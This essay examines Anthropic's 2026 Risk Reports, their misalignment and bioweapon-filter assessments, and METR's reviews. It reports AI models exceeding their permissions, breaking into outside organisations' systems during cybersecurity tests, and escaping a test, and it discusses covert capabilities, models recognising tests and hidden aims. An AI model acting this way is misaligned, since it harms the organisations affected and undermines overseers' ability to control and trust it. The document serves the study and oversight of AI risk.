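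Much of this harm would be indirect. A model that quietly did poor safety research would cause no immediate harm, but it might make the next model more dangerous. Accident records are therefore even less useful here than they were for recombinant DNA.

Anthropic separately claims that the list of pathways is good enough. The argument is weak because it rests largely on staff having thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and found these pathways.

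### From eight pathways to one rating

Anthropic next divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is behaviour that staff have already seen. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent if it would appear only in particular ones. The expected harm from each kind is roughly:

chance that it exists × harm it would do without safeguards × chance that safeguards fail

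Anthropic rates these factors in words:

| Misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm without safeguards | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low for this and the next factor combined | – | Low |

Anthropic staff have seen models misbehave, but they think those models were trying too hard to complete a task, not pursuing a hidden aim. They consider this behavior concerning but not catastrophic. Pervasive misalignment would be the worst case. Anthropic relies mainly on the argument that it is very unlikely, because the company is only moderately confident that it could limit the harm. It argues that a model with context-dependent misalignment would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do so.

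The argument for the safeguards has four steps. A misaligned model would probably try more than once, some attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, staff would notice at least one, and they would then intervene. If staff have a 20% chance of noticing any one attempt, they have an 89% chance of noticing at least one of ten. The argument is much weaker when one success would be irreversible, because staff still have only a 20% chance of noticing a single attempt. Anthropic makes a separate argument for that case.

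To combine the ratings, someone has to decide what the words mean. Suppose two readers accept every rating in the table but attach different numbers to the words. Both treat "high" as certainty and the unrated harm as a full catastrophe:

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat low" | 30% | 10% |
| "Low" | 10% | 1% |
| "Very low" | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected harm, known | 1% of a catastrophe | 0.01% |
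| Expected harm, unknown pervasive | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| Expected harm, unknown context-dependent | 1% | 0.01% |
| Total | 2.3% | 0.03% |

Reader A expects about 77 times as much harm as Reader B, although they agree on every word.

The overall rating must also include harm from unlisted pathways and from deliberately engineered misalignment, the second of which Anthropic rates "low" risk. The total risk cannot be smaller than any of its parts, so if "low" means the same thing throughout, the overall rating cannot be "very low". Yet Anthropic thought its arguments probably did support "very low" overall. Perhaps "low" here means "no higher than low", but Anthropic should have made that clear.

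Anthropic's earlier assessments show how imprecise such words are. In 2025 it called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the explanation that the models posed no "significant risk" of actions that would "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe, but "significant" is also vague. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the category stayed the same although the risk had risen. The UK's risk register also uses broad bands, but it publishes their boundaries, so anyone can argue that a hazard belongs in a different band.

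Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks the problem is industry-wide. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. SaferAI's numerical estimates were also imprecise, but readers could see how wide the ranges were.

### The claim that models cannot hide much

The most important step in the August argument is Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and limit them. Many later claims rely on staff having seen no sign of some kind of misalignment. As with a red team that finds no flaw, this is reassuring only if staff would probably have noticed a real problem.

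The same dependence affects the claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four arguments, each of which it rates more cautiously:

- Staff have seen nothing so severe in earlier models, which Anthropic trained in similar ways ("unlikely").
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle, and Anthropic doubts that ordinary training would go so far wrong ("somewhat unlikely").
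- A model that behaved well throughout its actual training would probably not turn out to be misaligned in use ("somewhat unlikely").
- Tests of the models' alignment found nothing of the kind ("unlikely").

Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose that, starting from an even chance, each "unlikely" argument alone would lower the probability to 10% and each "somewhat unlikely" one to 30%. Two of each would together lower it to about 0.2% if they were independent. If all four rested on the same evidence, the probability would stay at 10%. The actual probability is between these figures, because the arguments from earlier models and from tests both fail if models can hide.

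Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. It lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as models grow. This is a clear improvement on the Nimrod's safety case, which assumed the aircraft was safe. But the experiments with deliberately misaligned models are limited evidence for Claim 1, because detecting obvious misbehaviour does not show that staff could detect subtle misbehaviour. A more direct test would have one team train some models to conceal an aim and another team try to find it without knowing which models had one.

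### Why the rating rose

In February Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It raised the rating because it had become less certain, and senior staff had argued on both sides.

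On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner built the tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so the break-ins do not show that the models knew they were attacking real organisations.

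Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a different kind of incident. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In July, OpenAI's models also escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

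None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes those involving Claude to poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier documents. On that reading, the incidents were more examples of known misalignment and gave little reason to suspect that the models had a hidden aim.

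They did give people a reason to trust Anthropic's assessment less, because the company had misunderstood the conditions in which its models were running. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if an argument is sound and 10% if it contains a serious mistake, and there is a 5% chance that it does. The overall risk is then about 0.6%, six times what the argument implies. An assessor who learns of such mistakes should therefore raise the rating, even without finding a flaw in the argument. Anthropic raised its rating, whereas the Nimrod's project team kept its rating after a hot-air duct ruptured on another aircraft.

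The assessment was still incomplete when Anthropic published it, because staff had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK institute's tests. The count of three incidents was also wrong, because Anthropic had based it on a search of about 141,000 transcripts that missed a set of tests with internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, before METR had read any of them. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. They found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

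The new rating is harder to connect to any decision. When the report came out, Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. By late September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had said they were slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, to improve safety. Cotra links this slowdown to the wave of incidents, not to a change in anyone's risk rating.

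### Eleven months without filters

The August report also revealed a failure in the biological safeguards that Anthropic had introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and exchanged about 133 million messages and replies with the models.

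The Next Web reports that a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the records that would have alerted reviewers, so nobody saw a warning. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and many of these companies could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic concedes that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of these companies.

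Anthropic then searched for signs that anyone had taken advantage of the gap. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Staff follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Contractors doing authorised red-teaming | 378 | Read a random sample of 30 |
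| Other contractors | 62 | Read all 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations contained information with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. Even if staff judged all 30 sampled red-teaming transcripts correctly, up to about 35 of the 378 could have involved misuse, at 95% confidence. Intent is also hard to judge from those transcripts, because honest and dishonest red-teamers would ask much the same questions. The larger uncertainty is how many harmful conversations Claude Sonnet 5 failed to flag, which Anthropic could estimate by planting invented ones and counting how many it missed.

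Because of the gap, February's report also understated the risk of Anthropic's models helping people make known kinds of biological and chemical weapons. It rated that risk "very low", but the assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic now rates the risk at that time "low". Even a perfect evaluation of the filters would have missed the problem, because the assessors did not ask whether all traffic went through the filters.

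Anthropic's omission should have been easier to find than the one made by the UK's pandemic planners, because a company can list every route by which people reach its models, while nobody can list every disease that might emerge. The company could also count the replies its models produce and the replies its filters check, and require any difference to match a list of approved exceptions. An unexplained difference of 133 million would stand out even if nobody had imagined how it could arise.

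Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". It learned of another issue on the same platforms in April 2026, when an outsider reported that a few contractors were using models without permission. The contractors had had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic ended the access the day it received the report, and nobody had taken the model itself or any customer data.

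Company staff and testers are a less obvious group to assess than the public, but they often use models with fewer safeguards. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of GovAI warns that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent the settings where their models have been used. Chan was speaking about the summer's cybersecurity incidents, but the filter gap is a clearer example.

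### METR's three reviews

METR published one review of the February report and two of the August report. It agreed with Anthropic's rating each time, but it also criticised each assessment:

| METR's review | Section of the Risk Report | Rating it agreed with | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research and development, February | Very low | The report's evidence did not support the rating |
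| October 2026 | Misalignment, August | Low | The report was far from ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research and development, August | Low | The models might already have crossed a warning threshold |

In May, METR reviewed the section on the danger that AI would automate research and development too fast for society to adapt safely. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was small, offered answers that were too coarse, and asked questions in a way that could have affected the results. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

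On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because, since the model's release, its own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. This is a reasonable way to judge whether the rating was right, but part of the evidence became available only after people had used the model for about three months, so anyone deciding in February whether to release it would have had only the weaker argument.

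METR published its original criticisms alongside an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what the assessment looked like before outsiders checked it.

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

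METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement because an argument from limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model, while safeguards that work might keep working for a somewhat more capable one. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5, which the August report did not cover, by the time the October review appeared. If the risk is low only because models cannot yet cause a catastrophe, developers need to notice when that changes, and METR doubted that Anthropic could.

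METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was about noticing such a change. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's main software. Anthropic said this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI, the mark set in its policy.

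Doubling is a more precise standard than "significantly faster", but it is still hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast the same staff would have worked without AI. If staff estimate that AI makes them 1.7 times as fast, give or take 0.5, the true figure could be above or below the threshold of 2. Anthropic's clearest tests of research ability could not show whether the threshold had been crossed either, because its models already scored too high for the tests to register further improvement.

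METR's agreement with the ratings is weaker confirmation than it appears, because "low" covers a wide range and two assessors can both choose it while expecting very different amounts of harm. Assessors are more likely to disagree about a specific question, and METR and Anthropic did disagree about whether models have doubled the pace of research.

### What reviewers can see and publish

Outside reviewers can correct for a company's bias only if they see enough evidence and are free to report it. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording and improved a method in response to the company's comments, but did not change their conclusions. This is reassuring about the October review. However, if a company can veto reviews in secret, outsiders who see only favourable ones cannot tell whether it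 blocked others.

METR had better terms for the November review. Anthropic provided a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other information, and could redact only non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. This protects readers from some misleading omissions, but they still cannot check the redacted evidence.

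In October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. The METR staff could look for evidence that the Risk Reports don't mention, which might help them find problems like the filter gap. Unlike bank examiners, they have no legal power to demand documents or order changes, and they depend on Anthropic for their access.

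METR has also tried comparing companies. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies that build them. A reviewer who sees several companies can notice when one lacks a precaution that the others take.

Cotra thinks reviewers should spend less effort checking companies' claims and more producing new evidence, and should publish as much of that evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could judge both the developer and the evaluator. Some secrecy is justified, because detailing a safeguard's weaknesses could help an attacker. But a company can usually describe a failure in general terms without explaining how to repeat it.

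Claude made a similar criticism of the August report. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the misalignment section for omissions and misleading statements. The Next Web reports that the model's 24-minute review described the section as largely faithful but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also noted that a method for keeping tests out of the training data had repeatedly failed, and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. The criticisms are useful because outsiders can follow them up, but the favourable parts of the review provide little assurance, because Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment and a model with strong covert capabilities could also have written a reassuring review.

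None of METR's three reviews covered the section on biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic reported the filter gap. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, can demand an outside review of a Risk Report but had not done so when the August report appeared. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the report but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. No rival had published a comparable account of its safeguards, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic had more failures than other developers or just reported more of them.
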